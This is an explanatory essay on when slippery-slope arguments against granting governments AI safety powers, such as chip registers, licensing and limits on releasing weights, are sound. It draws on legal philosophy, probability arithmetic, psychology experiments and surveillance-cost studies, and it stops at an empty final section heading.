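# Slippery-slope arguments against granting AI safety powers, and when they are warranted

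## What a slippery-slope argument claims and when it is a fallacy

A slippery-slope argument is an argument against taking a step that looks harmless, or even good, because it would make a worse step more likely later. Lawyers and philosophers have disputed the merits of such arguments for decades, mostly in debates over free speech, abortion, euthanasia and gun control. They now come up in AI policy, where governments are considering powers over AI developers, models and chips to prevent severe harm, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a system escaping its operators' control. Some people oppose these powers outright, while others would accept a particular power on its own but oppose it because they fear what it might lead to.

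Suppose a government proposes a register of large AI chips. Training the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI, takes many thousands of specialised processors, so a list of their owners is also a rough list of who could build such a model. An engineer might find the register reasonable but still oppose it, because she worries that in ten years a different government will use it to decide who may run a large computing cluster, for what purpose and on what terms.

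The register is the first step (A), the power now proposed, which she judges acceptable or good on its own. Control over who may compute is the feared outcome (B), the later power or use that she opposes and thinks A makes more likely. B could arrive through a new law that requires a permit for every large cluster. It could also arrive without a new law, if officials used the existing register to find and harass chip owners whose politics they disliked. This second route would be repurposing, the use of a power for an end other than the one that justified granting it.

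### The powers in dispute

The engineer is worried about AI safety powers, meaning legal authority over AI developers, models or chips that is justified by the need to prevent severe harm. "AI regulation" is a broader category. According to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), American state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, of which almost 150 became law, and many of those concern deepfakes or biased decision software. The main AI safety powers are listed below.

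| Power | What it lets officials do | What repurposing would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Require developers to tell a government office when a model causes, or nearly causes, serious harm | The office combs the reports for material to use against a company that has annoyed the government |
| Audits | Send inspectors to check a developer's safety practices | Inspectors use their access to police a model's political opinions |
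| Mandatory testing with power to block release | Hold back a model until it passes tests for severe dangers | The agency withholds approval until the developer changes the model's answers on lawful but unwelcome subjects |
| Licensing | Forbid the training or sale of frontier models without a permit | Ministers hand permits to established firms and keep their rivals out |
| Chip registration | Record who owns large stocks of AI chips and where the chips are | Officials use the list to decide who may compute |
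| Limits on releasing weights | Forbid a developer to publish the trained parameters (weights) of a dangerous model | Officials suppress harmless open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can run, because they cannot censor them |

Some of these powers start closer to B than others. A licensing office can already refuse a developer, while a chip register would need a further law or order before anyone could use it that way. But the register reaches more people. Curl and Rozenshtein note that rules aimed further upstream, towards the chip makers, tend to be blunter, and a register of processors would cover climate modellers and film studios as well as AI companies.

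### What the objector has to show

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, by the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003), gives the definition that best fits the engineer's worry. On his account, a slope exists wherever decision A ends up "materially increasing the probability that others will bring about decision B". B need not be inevitable, or even likely. The others are later legislators, judges or voters who do not share the engineer's view of B. Volokh deliberately did not require the slide to be gradual, or B to be in some sense more of the same thing as A.

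Philosophers have wanted a narrower definition. LaFollette (2005), in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, objected that Volokh's definition includes every argument from bad consequences, and he reserved the term for cases in which A leads to B through a series of small, analogous steps. The objection goes too far. LaFollette's own example of an ordinary bad consequence is that a 90 mph speed limit would cause more deaths. Volokh's definition excludes this example because a road death is not a decision made by a later legislator.

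Douglas Walton (2015), in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, was stricter still and set ten requirements. Together, they describe someone considering a first action and a critic who predicts a sequence of further ones. The early steps look minor, but forces that Walton calls drivers, such as precedent or public acceptance, make each next step harder to resist. Somewhere in a grey zone, at a point nobody can identify in advance, the person loses the ability to stop, and the sequence ends in catastrophe. Walton's model case is a father who warns his daughter against trying heroin even once.

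That template fits addiction very well but legislation badly. A parliament can repeal a chip register, so anyone who claims that control will be lost has to show why repeal would fail. The engineer also never had control to lose, since she has only one vote and fears how other people will use theirs. Walton offered his scheme partly to counter Eric Lode's 1999 argument that slippery-slope arguments are a family with no single shared form, but he conceded that refuting Lode would take a large and representative set of examples. The wide definition is more useful for a decision about AI safety powers, because B would be just as bad whether it came through gradual changes to thresholds or through one emergency order.

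The wide definition also has a gap, because Volokh wrote about legislatures and courts and said he had not looked closely at administrative or executive decisions. Agencies would hold most AI safety powers, and they may be able to repurpose them without a legislative vote or a court ruling.

It also doesn't settle whether a given argument is a fallacy, because almost any law changes the odds of some later law. Frederick Schauer remarked in 1985, in a passage Volokh quotes, that exaggeration in many slippery-slope claims lets the "cognoscenti" sneer at all of them. Whether an argument deserves to be dismissed depends on the kind of link the speaker asserts between A and B, which may be logical, conceptual or causal.

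### Logical slopes: the reasons for A commit us to B

In LaFollette's account, the logical version starts with a proposal to do x for reason R. But R equally justifies y, and y is wrong, so R does not justify x. He calls this a consistency argument, not a slippery slope, because it involves no prediction about what anyone will do.

The form is valid. The charge of fallacy holds when x and y differ in a way that matters to R. If the case for the register is that a few thousand advanced chips are enough to train a model capable of severe harm, that reason does not apply to a student's laptop, and an objector who says the register "commits us" to controlling laptops is mistaken. But if a minister defends the register by saying that the state ought to know who owns powerful tools, the objector is right, because that reason also covers laptops and printing presses.

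Even then she has refuted a reason and not the register, which may stand perfectly well on a different one.

The strength of a slippery-slope argument therefore depends largely on how people word the reason for the first step. In the 1970s the village of Skokie, Illinois, tried to stop a Nazi group from demonstrating there. The federal appeals court struck down the village's ordinance. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (2003), the economists Rizzo and Whitman reconstruct the court's reasoning that if "psychic trauma" to onlookers is enough to justify halting a demonstration, then anger, unrest or mere dispute may be enough too, and nothing remains of free speech. LaFollette replies that a ban could rest on the special harm of such speech to Jews, which would not justify silencing everyone who is unpopular. The court's argument works only against the broad reason, so someone drafting an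 AI safety power can write a narrow reason into the statute.

### Conceptual slopes: no sharp line lies between A and B

A register that starts at 10,000 chips could as well start at 9,999, and so on down to one. This is the paradox of the heap, or *sorites*. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, but removing enough of them leaves a single grain. It is a fallacy to infer that a data centre and a home computer do not really differ just because every step between them is tiny. Walton notes that a textbook by Thouless listed this fallacy in 1930. Speed limits and voting ages are also arbitrary at the margin, but they are still useful.

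A slippery-slope argument is stronger when people decide cases one at a time and compare each with the last. According to Walton, Schauer argued that someone moving in small steps cannot know where to draw the line. Rizzo and Whitman call the combination "sorites with precedent", and Whitman returned to it in Agoraphilia's *The Constraining and Enabling Roles of Precedent* (2005), arguing that a series of small decisions can extend a term to circumstances radically unlike the first case. The engineer would have reason to worry if a statute referred only to "large" stocks of chips and left officials to decide what that meant. She has much less reason to worry about a number that only the legislature can change.

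A chain of comparisons can also mislead when the basis of comparison changes. Rizzo and Whitman observe that an orange is like a banana and a banana is like a cigar, but an orange is not like a cigar, because the basis has changed from fruit to shape. An official could make the same mistake with computers. A rented cloud server resembles a privately owned cluster because either can train a model, and a home machine resembles the rented server because both run the same software, but it does not follow that the home machine belongs on the register. However, the claim that officials will reason this way is a prediction about behaviour rather than a point about concepts.

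### Causal slopes: A would help to bring B about

A causal slope is a forecast that A will lead to B. It can come true even when A and B are easy to tell apart and no principle connects them. Volokh describes several mechanisms. A may make B cheaper, create a need for harsher enforcement, prompt demands for equal treatment or simpler administration, change attitudes, pass as too small a change to fight, shift political power, or build political momentum.

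Volokh's leading example, the claim that gun registration leads to confiscation, closely resembles the chip register. He lists six routes from registration to confiscation and finds only two fairly plausible: the police could use a register to identify which homes to search, and the register might also give them legal grounds for the search. Barriers to confiscation itself also matter. When he republished the article in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June*, he added that the Supreme Court had since held gun confiscation unconstitutional in *Heller* (2008), though the vote was 5–4 and a later court might overturn the decision.

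Causal slippery-slope arguments go wrong in several ways, most often by treating what could happen as what will happen. In February 2015 Britain allowed the creation of babies with genetic material from three people, and opponents called it the first step towards designer babies. *The Economist* answered that approving one procedure does not mean automatically approving others. Walton rightly sides with the magazine, because the opponents had named a first step and a last one but none in between. But the magazine's reply would not answer an opponent who claimed only that the approval made designer babies more likely, and who could explain how. Rizzo and Whitman say explicitly that a slippery-slope argument need only claim that the first step makes the later outcome more likely.

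A slippery-slope argument can also fail for lack of evidence. LaFollette contrasts a counsellor who tells an alcoholic not to take even one drink with a busybody who tells two devoted parents that one dinner out will lead them to spend the college fund on a cruise. The counsellor knows what happened the last few times her client took one drink, while the busybody has no such evidence. LaFollette concludes that a speaker with evidence should present it and drop the talk of slopes, and that a speaker without it has only rhetoric. This advice is sound, but it does not rule out slippery-slope arguments, because a good causal slope argument consists of evidence that A raises the chance of B, whatever one calls it.

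Some speakers treat how terrible B would be as evidence that it is likely. LaFollette points out that a nuclear meltdown is equally terrible whether someone predicts it from nuclear power or from educating the poor, but only the first prediction is worth taking seriously. The same point applies to both supporters and opponents of AI safety powers. A surveillance state and an engineered pandemic would both be terrible, but that doesn't show whether a chip register would make either one more or less likely.

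The subtlest mistake is to assume that one measure led to another when both had the same cause. During the American fight over compulsory health insurance, opponents warned that the government would next make people buy broccoli. The Incidental Economist pointed out that if both mandates passed, a common agenda would be a likelier explanation than the first mandate causing the second. Likewise, a government determined to control computation might enact a register and then permits, but it might have gone straight to permits if the register had failed. Volokh explains in a footnote, quoted in Fallacy Files' *Slippery Slope*, that he left out historical case studies because it is "generally very hard to tell" whether one legal change caused another.

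The absence of B doesn't settle whether the argument was sound, either. Rizzo and Whitman distinguish slippery-slope arguments from slippery-slope events and note that a persuasive argument can prevent the event. That is fair, but it doesn't entitle a forecaster to treat B's arrival as proof that he was right and its absence as proof that people listened to him.

### Why a line drawn today may not hold

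The natural reply to the engineer is that she should accept the register and refuse the permits. Rizzo and Whitman call this the automaton objection, because slope arguments seem to treat future decision-makers as machines that cannot say no. The law professor Rick Hills makes the same objection when he writes that every slope has its "conceptual ledge", a distinction where people can stop if they look for one. Volokh quotes him in *A Misconception About Slippery Slope Arguments* and disagrees.

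The disagreement is about whose judgment matters. Volokh asks whether other citizens, judges and legislators are likely to draw a line between A and B, not whether we can. B can follow even if only some of them fail to draw it. Suppose 45 members of a 100-member chamber already want compute permits and 55 do not. If living with a register for some years persuades six of the 55, permits pass, even though the other 49 still distinguish a register from permits.

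In September 1993 the vice chairwoman of the regional health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, told the *New York Times* that there was no "slippery slope" towards a total ban on smoking in public places; the commission's concern was minors' access to cigarette machines. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments* recounts that the commission later banned smoking in all places of public accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. She may have been sincere, and the commission may have been heading towards a ban anyway, so the episode does not show that the rule on machines caused it. But it does show that such an assurance is a poor guide to what a regulator will do later.

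Walton is more hopeful about drawing lines. He thinks one of the most important questions to ask about a slope argument is whether a bright line can be drawn through the grey zone. He allows a critic to press this point before anyone knows where the line will go, because courts are practised at finding one. That is reasonable where courts will hear the cases and the agency will obey their rulings, but weaker for a power that officials exercise in secret.

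People are also not very good at keeping to distinctions. Lode, as LaFollette quotes him, thought that we tend to conflate closely related cases even when logic separates them. David Enoch's *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* (2001) treats this weakness as the whole basis of slope arguments and then uses it to argue against them. If we are bad at keeping to distinctions, we are presumably bad at keeping to the one between good and bad slope arguments, so we had better not start using them. This objection works best against people who treat slopes as a general reason for refusing things, and less well against someone who names one mechanism and offers evidence for it.

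Being persuaded by a chain of cases doesn't prove that someone is reasoning badly. In *Analogical Persuasion*, Baker and Mezzetti (2020) built a mathematical model in which advocates present a sequence of analogies to a judge, and found conditions under which such a "parade of horribles" persuades a fully rational judge. Their paper is preliminary and models courts rather than parliaments.

Another objection on Rizzo and Whitman's list, which they call the presentism objection, is harder to answer. If later voters choose B, they presumably think B is good, and it is unclear why the engineer's present opinion should outrank theirs. LaFollette supports the objection with historical examples. Defenders of slavery warned that freed black men might one day become governors and judges, and in 1792 Thomas Taylor mocked the rights of women on the ground that rights for animals would come next. Some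 of those forecasts were accurate, but the speakers were wrong to think that B would be bad. The engineer therefore has to argue that control over who may compute would be bad, not just new.

### The arithmetic of chains

How much weight any of this deserves depends on how much granting A adds to the probability of B, which is the chance of B if the government grants A minus the chance of B if it refuses. The figures below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

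Suppose the path from the register to control over computing has four steps. The register survives its first years; the legislature extends it to smaller machines; a new law makes registration a condition of running them; officials begin to refuse registration for reasons unrelated to safety. Give each step a 70% chance, provided that the ones before it have happened. Then the chance of the whole chain is

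$$0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 \approx 0.24.$$

Although each of the four steps is more likely than not, the outcome has less than one chance in four. Each step would need a probability of about 84% for the outcome to have an even chance. A story can therefore sound convincing at every step and still be a poor forecast, so it helps to have an objector spell out the steps.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also understate the risk. Early steps may make later ones more likely. If the chances rise from 70% to 80%, 90% and 90%, for example, the whole chain has a 45% chance. A may also lead to B by more than one path. Two independent chains of 24% give a 42% chance that at least one reaches the end. It is therefore also a fallacy to call a fear groundless because one elaborate story about how it could come true is unlikely.

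B might also happen without A. Say there is a 10% chance that some government imposes compute permits whether or not a register exists. If the register adds one chain leading to permits with a probability of 24%, the total chance of B rises to about 32%, an increase of 22 points. If permits had a 40% chance of arriving anyway, the register would add only 14 points, so refusing it would do less to prevent them.

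Volokh also notes in a footnote that refusing A may itself bring about B, for instance through a backlash against the people who blocked A. After a serious AI disaster, a frightened legislature with no register to build on might impose permits within weeks. If this raised the chance of B without a register from 10% to 35%, while the chance with a register stayed at 32%, the register would reduce the chance of B by 3 percentage points, and the engineer's fear of B would be a reason to vote for the register.

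## How people judge slippery-slope arguments

The engineer has to persuade other people, and psychologists have tested how people react to arguments like hers. Much of their work starts from a theory of how people ought to react. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, argued that slippery-slope arguments and several other textbook fallacies can be strong or weak depending on their content. Corner's (2008) doctoral thesis, *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation*, gives a weak example and a strong one that differ in content but not in form. Few people believe that gay marriage will lead to people marrying their pets, as one American campaign group warned, but it seems very likely that voluntary identity cards would become compulsory.

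### Probability and badness

On the Bayesian account, a person's belief in a claim is a probability between 0 and 1, and Bayes' theorem gives the rule for changing it when evidence arrives. If *h* is the claim and *e* is the evidence, then

$$P(h\mid e)=\frac{P(e\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e\mid h)\,P(h)+P(e\mid \text{not-}h)\,P(\text{not-}h)}.$$

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that a chip register will lead to compute permits. She then learns that the bill's sponsors removed a clause that forbade using the register for permits. She thinks sponsors would do this 60% of the time if permits were coming and 30% of the time if they were not. By Bayes' rule, her estimate should rise from 20% to (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.36, or about 33%. If she thought they were equally likely to remove the clause either way, her estimate should not change.

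Probability is only half of the account, because a slippery-slope argument recommends a decision. The standard rule for decisions under uncertainty multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

$$\text{expected utility}=\sum_i P(x_i)\,U(x_i).$$

A 30% chance of an outcome with a badness of 50 therefore counts for as much as a 5% chance of one with a badness of 300. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) point out in *The Slippery Slope Argument* that it can be rational to avoid an action that has only a small chance of ending badly, if the bad ending is catastrophic enough. This is compatible with LaFollette's warning about meltdowns, because a terrible B gives the argument more weight without making B more likely.

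The theory as stated uses the probability of B given A, which can be high even when A makes no difference to whether B happens. It should instead multiply the badness of B by how much A raises the probability of B.

### How closely people follow the theory

Corner and colleagues gave 60 psychology students at Cardiff University four short stories each. The topics were voluntary euthanasia, identity cards, newspaper deliveries to a small shop, and ending postal deliveries to houses with vicious dogs. Each story contained a slippery-slope argument, which the students rated from 0 (unconvincing) to 10 (very convincing). The researchers varied how likely the feared outcome seemed and how bad it was, which made four versions of every story.

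In the euthanasia story Corner describes, the worse outcome was "medical murder" and the milder one was that other patients would feel their lives were less worthwhile. In the version meant to make medical murder seem likely, the British Medical Association warned that clear guidelines would be difficult to write. In the version meant to make it seem unlikely, the association promised strict guidelines and said that doctors who broke them would be struck off.

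Students rated the arguments about one point higher when the outcome was likely, and slightly more than one point higher when it was very bad. Each factor accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in ratings. The theory also predicts that the two factors multiply, so an outcome that is both likely and very bad should raise ratings by more than the sum of the two separate effects. The ratings tended in that direction, but not reliably. The researchers suspected that they had too few participants, and say they found the effect in later work.

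So people do not treat all slippery-slope arguments alike, and they rate some higher for the right reasons. But the students learned from the stories how likely the outcome was. In a dispute over a chip register, no trusted source provides that likelihood, and estimating it is the main difficulty. The students also trusted the promised guidelines, whereas the engineer's worry is that a future government will not honour such promises.

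In another of Corner's experiments, people's judgments departed from the theory. The experiment used ordinary arguments from bad consequences, not slopes, and varied how much people would have to give up to avoid the outcome. How bad an outcome is should not depend on how much people must give up to avoid it, but participants rated the same outcome as slightly less bad, by about a third of a point, when avoiding it required a big sacrifice. Corner's tentative explanation is that people play down a danger that they don't want to act on. If the same thing happens with slopes, someone who badly wants the protection of an AI safety power may come to see its misuse as less bad.

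### How one classification changes the next

A second experiment by Corner and colleagues is more useful to the engineer because it tested one way a slope might work. People classify new cases by comparing them with cases they have already classified. If they admit a borderline case to a category, the boundary moves outwards, and a case that used to fall outside may now fall inside. The researchers call this category boundary re-appraisal.

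Participants read about an invented dispute in Finland. The government gave protected status to places with an "unusually high number of large animal species", where nobody could then build housing. Places with 224 and 259 species had the status, while places with 114 and 149 did not. Participants then learned that one more place had the status; half read that it had 194 species and half that it had 218. Thirty of the 60 participants had to decide whether a further place, with 179 species, deserved protection.

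Of the 15 who had read about the place with 194 species, 11 protected the new one, compared with none of the 15 who had read about the place with 218. The groups differed because the nearest unprotected place was 30 species away from the new one, while the place with 194 was only 15 away and the place with 218 was 39 away.

The other 30 participants read the same facts as a slippery-slope argument, in which a housing association had little objection to protecting the first place but feared that this would lead to protection for the one with 179 species. These participants found the argument more convincing when the first place had 194 species (an average rating of 4.0) than when it had 218 (2.6). Their worry was therefore greatest in the same conditions in which other people did extend protection from the first place to the second.

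Corner, Hahn and Oaksford extended the finding in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (2011). When the two ends of a slope were more similar, people were more likely to put them in the same category and found the argument stronger. People who were more confident in their classification also tended to rate the argument as stronger.

A chip register could slide in this way if the statute covered only "large" stocks. If the agency has registered sites with 10,000 chips and exempted sites with 2,000, a site with 5,000 is closer to the exempt ones. Once the agency registers a site with 7,000, the 5,000-chip site is closer to a registered one. A fixed threshold in the statute would stop this. The students who judged the Finnish sites had no such threshold.

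This is real evidence for one mechanism, but the Finnish dispute was made up and the students had nothing at stake in it. It also supports only one of the engineer's fears, that the agency will stretch the category of "large cluster" to register smaller and smaller sites. The experiments aren't evidence about whether an official would use the register to harass political opponents, because that wouldn't depend on a mistake about what counts as a large cluster.

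### What listeners infer about the speaker

Listeners also draw conclusions about the person who makes a slippery-slope argument. In *Slippery Slope Arguments imply opposition to change*, Haigh, Wood and Stewart showed 23 people 24 such arguments and asked what they could infer about the speaker's attitude to the first step. In one, the speaker argued that legalising voluntary euthanasia would ultimately lead to legalising involuntary euthanasia. On average, participants inferred opposition to the first step from 76.8% of the arguments and support from 0.5%. Most of the remaining answers were irrelevant or just paraphrased the argument.

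This is awkward for the engineer, who likes the register but opposes it because of what might follow. Haigh and colleagues did not distinguish people who dislike the first step from people who only fear its consequences, and her listeners may not either. They may respond by defending the register, which she already likes.

Two further experiments suggest that the engineer needs to be careful how she explains herself. In one, researchers tracked the eyes of 24 students as they read stories containing the arguments. Readers took about 1.9 seconds to get past the predicted outcome when the speaker opposed the first step or had no stated view, but 2.2 seconds when the story had said the speaker strongly favoured it. In the other, 45 different students rated the arguments as less persuasive when they came from a supporter of the first step. None of the stories had a speaker who would accept the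 step on its own but opposed it on balance, so these findings might not apply to the engineer. It would still be sensible for her to state her overall position before praising the register.

In another study, Haigh and colleagues asked 45 students how likely each feared outcome was, and how likely it would be if the first step happened. The average answers were 18% and 25%. The students gave both estimates after reading the argument, so the difference measures how much more likely they thought the first step would make the outcome, not whether the argument had changed their minds. Haigh and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the arguments had raised the perceived probability of the outcome.

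The gap is also smaller than the added probability of B, because the 18% already allows for the chance that the first step happens. If the students thought that the first step had an even chance of happening, then

$$0.18 = 0.5\times 0.25 + 0.5\times P(B\mid \text{not-}A),$$

which puts the chance of B without A at 11%. The first step would then add 14 percentage points, twice the gap between the two averages.

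Even so, the students thought most of the feared outcomes were unlikely, and in the persuasiveness study the average rating was close to neutral even when the speaker's views fitted the argument. Haigh and colleagues suggest that some speakers may care more about declaring their opposition than about convincing anyone. A more extreme prediction serves that purpose better, however improbable it is. The number of people predicting that an AI law will end in tyranny may therefore be better evidence of how strongly they dislike the law than of where it will lead.

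### Who finds these arguments convincing

The largest set of experiments comes from Anderson (2025), who worked with Daan Scheepers and Benjamin Ruisch on 15 studies in the United States, the Netherlands, Finland and Chile. They tested whether conservatives, liberals or people at both political extremes are most receptive to slippery-slope arguments.

In the first study, 200 Americans read six arguments and rated each on a nine-point scale from "completely illogical" to "completely logical". The researchers told them to judge whether the conclusion followed, regardless of whether they agreed with it. In one argument, eating a single cookie tonight would lead to eating ten tomorrow and then to regaining 15 pounds. In another, being ten minutes late today would lead to never turning up at all. The researchers avoided contested issues such as abortion so that conservatives would not favour an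 argument because they liked its conclusion.

The table gives the results of the first seven studies. The coefficient β measures how strongly ratings rose with conservatism or with extremity (distance from the political centre). A β of 0.31 means that someone one standard deviation more conservative than average gave ratings 0.31 standard deviations higher.

| Study | Participants | Conservatism (β) | Extremity (β) |
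|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 200 Americans, online | .31 | −.12 |
| 1b | 276 students at an American university | .16 | −.07 |
| 1c | 251 Americans, online, with six new arguments | .30 | −.02 |
| 1d | 251 Americans, online, rating likelihood on a 100-point scale | .16 | −.02 |
| 2a | 214 people in the Netherlands | .19 | −.13 |
| 2b | 200 people in Finland | .22 | −.15 |
| 2c | 200 people in Chile | .24 | −.15 |

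The association with conservatism is statistically significant in every row. The association with extremity is significant only in Chile, where people further from the centre found the arguments slightly less logical. When the researchers pooled all their survey studies, the association was .24 for conservatism and indistinguishable from zero (−.04) for extremity.

A β of .24 means that ideology accounts for about 6% of the differences between people. The pattern is real but reveals very little about any one person, so a guess about how the engineer votes is no reason to dismiss her argument. The pattern may not hold for arguments about AI, since none of the 12 arguments in these studies mentions AI and only one, about lowering the drinking age, concerns a law. Anderson acknowledges that extremity might matter after all when an argument suits people's politics.

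The researchers also looked for the pattern outside surveys by collecting about 57,000 comments from four political forums on Reddit in February 2024. They had ChatGPT score each comment for slippery-slope thinking from 0 to 2. The average was 0.47 on the conservative forums and 0.40 on the liberal ones. This is weak evidence, partly because two of the researchers scored a sample by hand and agreed with ChatGPT on only about two-thirds of the comments. A Democrat was also president at the time, and people may warn about slippery slopes more often when their opponents are in power.

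A more serious limit is that none of these studies measured whether the predicted slides happen, and how convincing people find an argument is not evidence of whether the slope exists. Anderson suggests that slippery-slope thinking may make small social changes "seem more disastrous than they are", but the data cannot show whether conservatives overestimate the danger or liberals underestimate it.

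People who find slippery-slope arguments convincing aren't necessarily suspicious of state power. In a study of 300 Americans, those who rated the arguments as more logical were also more likely to support harsher criminal sentences. *Slippery slope thinking links religiosity to punishment* (Anderson, Ruisch and Kouchaki, 2026) found that more religious people were more inclined to slippery-slope thinking, and that this partly explained why they favoured more punishment, especially for minor offences. Someone who expects small lapses to grow into large ones might therefore want a strict AI regulator.

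### Quick judgments and added steps

Anderson attributes the political difference to conservatives relying more on intuition. In a study of 404 people, the researchers measured intuitive thinking with two questionnaires and a set of trick questions. In one question, Emily's father has three daughters, the first two are named April and May, and the participant has to name the third. The quick answer is June, but the correct one is Emily. More intuitive people rated slippery-slope arguments as more logical, and this statistically accounted for a little over a quarter of the link between conservatism and those ratings. Because this evidence is correlational, it cannot show that intuition is the cause.

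The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 501 people. Half read instructions to think carefully, ticked a box promising to do so, and had to wait ten seconds before rating each argument. Their average rating was 4.00 on the nine-point scale, compared with 4.49 for the others. The drop was about one point among conservatives and 0.2 among liberals, which fits the theory. However, the effect did not differ significantly with ideology (p = .105), so the safer conclusion is only that careful thought lowered ratings overall.

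Careful thought might not lower people's ratings of every slippery-slope argument. A moment's thought shows that eating one cookie needn't lead to gaining 15 pounds, but a legislator who thinks carefully about a chip register might notice a danger she had missed.

The arithmetic of chains is a reason to spell out the steps of a slope, but doing so can mislead people by making the argument seem more logical. In another experiment in the series, half of 500 participants read complete arguments, such as one in which Dan spends an extra $5 today, an extra $20 tomorrow, and before long is broke. The other half read the same arguments without the middle step. People found the complete versions more logical, and conservatives differed from liberals only on those.

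Yet the complete story cannot be more probable than the short one, because it describes just one of the many ways Dan could go broke. People can reasonably raise their estimate if the middle step shows them a route they had not considered, but an extra $20 adds little new information. An objector who lists the steps from a register to permits makes her forecast easier to check, but she may also make it sound more likely than it is. Her listeners need to estimate the probability of each step and multiply.

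### Whether people can tell good slope arguments from bad ones

Biases like these support David Enoch's argument, in *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments*, against using such arguments at all. A slippery-slope argument is good only when it concerns a distinction that people are bad at keeping to, so using these arguments properly requires knowing which distinctions those are. Enoch thinks we are also imperfect at identifying them.

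Enoch argues that using good slippery-slope arguments leads people to use bad ones. This is itself a slippery-slope argument, so it needs the same kind of support as any other. Its weight depends on how much using good slope arguments raises the chance of using bad ones, and on how much harm the bad ones would do. People's imperfect ability to tell the two apart isn't enough to settle either question. Doctors still examine lumps even though they can't always tell harmless ones from dangerous ones.

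Corner answers a simpler version of the charge by observing that weak slippery-slope arguments do not make the whole form fallacious. The experiments provide a better answer to Enoch. The Cardiff students rated arguments highest when the outcomes were likely and very bad, and lowest when they were unlikely and milder. Accepting the good arguments did not lead the students to accept all of them. These ratings are averages from a classroom where the stories supplied the evidence, so they do not prove that legislators would judge as well in a heated debate. But they are evidence against the claim that people are bound to fail at telling good slippery-slope arguments from bad ones.

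Anderson found that a needless middle step made arguments look better, which is the kind of error Enoch expects. But a ten-second wait and a request to think carefully made weak arguments look worse, so at least some of the error comes from haste. A legislative committee could apply the same remedy to the engineer's warning by having each member write down, before the debate begins, how likely compute permits are with a register and how likely they are without one.

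## How a first power lowers the cost of the next

A register could change those two numbers by doing part of the work that compute permits require. Permits would then be cheaper to run, and people who had rejected them as too expensive might accept them. Volokh calls this a cost-lowering slippery slope.

### From registering guns to confiscating them

Suppose a government wants to confiscate guns but does not know who owns them. The Volokh Conspiracy says the police can search every home, rely on informers, or put up with many owners ignoring the law. Searching every home is expensive and infuriates people who own no gun and might otherwise have supported the ban. With a register of gun owners, the police need only visit those who have not handed in their guns, which costs less and angers fewer people.

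A voter might think confiscation would make her safer and be willing to pay up to $60 a year in tax for it. If the police had to search every home, confiscation would cost her $100, so she would vote no. Once a register exists, confiscation would cost her only $30 more, so she would vote yes. Her values haven't changed, and she isn't committing the sunk cost fallacy, because the money for the register is gone whichever way she votes.

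More generally, if *b* is what B is worth to a voter, *c*₀ is its cost without A and *c*₁ is its remaining cost once A exists, she changes sides when

$$c_1 < b < c_0.$$

People who think confiscation is wrong put *b* at zero or below, so no saving will persuade them, while people who value it at $150 supported it all along. The strength of the slope therefore depends on how far the cost drops and on how many people value confiscation at less than the old cost but more than the new one. A few such people can be enough to change the outcome. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cost-Lowering Slippery Slopes as Multi-Peaked Preferences Slippery Slopes* gives a hypothetical vote on street cameras in which support for the harsher option rises from 42% to 60% once the government has paid for the cameras.

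The formula leaves out that A may already provide part of what the voter wanted from B, which favours the register. If registration helps the police solve crimes, and she values that at $35, confiscation adds only $25 worth of safety for her and is no longer worth paying $30 for. Similarly, a legislator who wanted compute permits mainly to find out who could train a dangerous model might lose interest in them once he could learn that from a register.

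Volokh lists four things that a first measure can supply: information, tools, experience and legal power. Experience matters because people often oppose a policy they like in theory if they expect the government to run it badly. A small school-voucher scheme may win them over to a large one if it works, or put them off if it fails. Volokh also borrows an example from the law professor Peter Swire. When the American government introduced Social Security numbers, it assured people that they would not serve as national identity numbers, but once the system existed, it was tempting to use the numbers for much else.

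An official who can repurpose a power without a vote makes the same calculation as the voter. He may want to harass a critic but be unable to justify a month of investigators' time, while ten minutes searching a database is easier to justify or to hide.

### How far the cost of tracking fell

Police surveillance shows how large such savings can be. The US Supreme Court case *United States v. Jones* (2012) concerned a GPS device that police had attached to a suspect's car and monitored for 28 days. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimated what the same tracking would cost by other methods.

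"Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance" values an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour. Following a car covertly takes five agents in five cars, which costs $275 an hour including running costs. With a radio beeper on the suspect's car, two agents in one car can follow it. A GPS device takes four agent-hours to fit and remove, plus a monthly fee of about $40. A phone company can locate a phone without sending anyone out.

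| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| Beeper and one car | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone tracking through Sprint, the cheapest carrier | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

Tracking a target for four weeks with five cars cost 770 times as much as using a GPS device. A beeper cost only about 60% less than the cars, because two agents still had to stay on duty day and night. GPS was so cheap because it did away with the agents. Similarly, an AI safety power that still needs many people for each target will stay fairly expensive to misuse.

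The estimates leave out the price of equipment, which suits the question here because a government that has adopted A has already bought it. But they measure the cost of tracking, not how much more tracking the police did. Bankston and Soltani cite a survey in which 83% of more than 70 law enforcement agencies used GPS to track suspects, but the survey doesn't measure how many of those suspects the police would otherwise have followed by car. The savings also came mostly from new technology, not from an earlier law, so the figures cannot show that one grant of power led to another.

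Courts can also restore some of the cost. All nine justices in *Jones* agreed, though for different reasons, that the police had carried out a search of the kind the Fourth Amendment restricts. A radio report cited by Bankston and Soltani found that teams of six to eight agents then replaced GPS trackers in many cases. Bankston and Soltani propose that the Fourth Amendment should apply whenever a new method costs a tenth as much as the old one or less, though they admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. A legislature could still borrow the idea for a chip register and require a warrant for any use of the data that would have cost officials at least ten times as much without the register.

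### Whether governments use a cheaper power more

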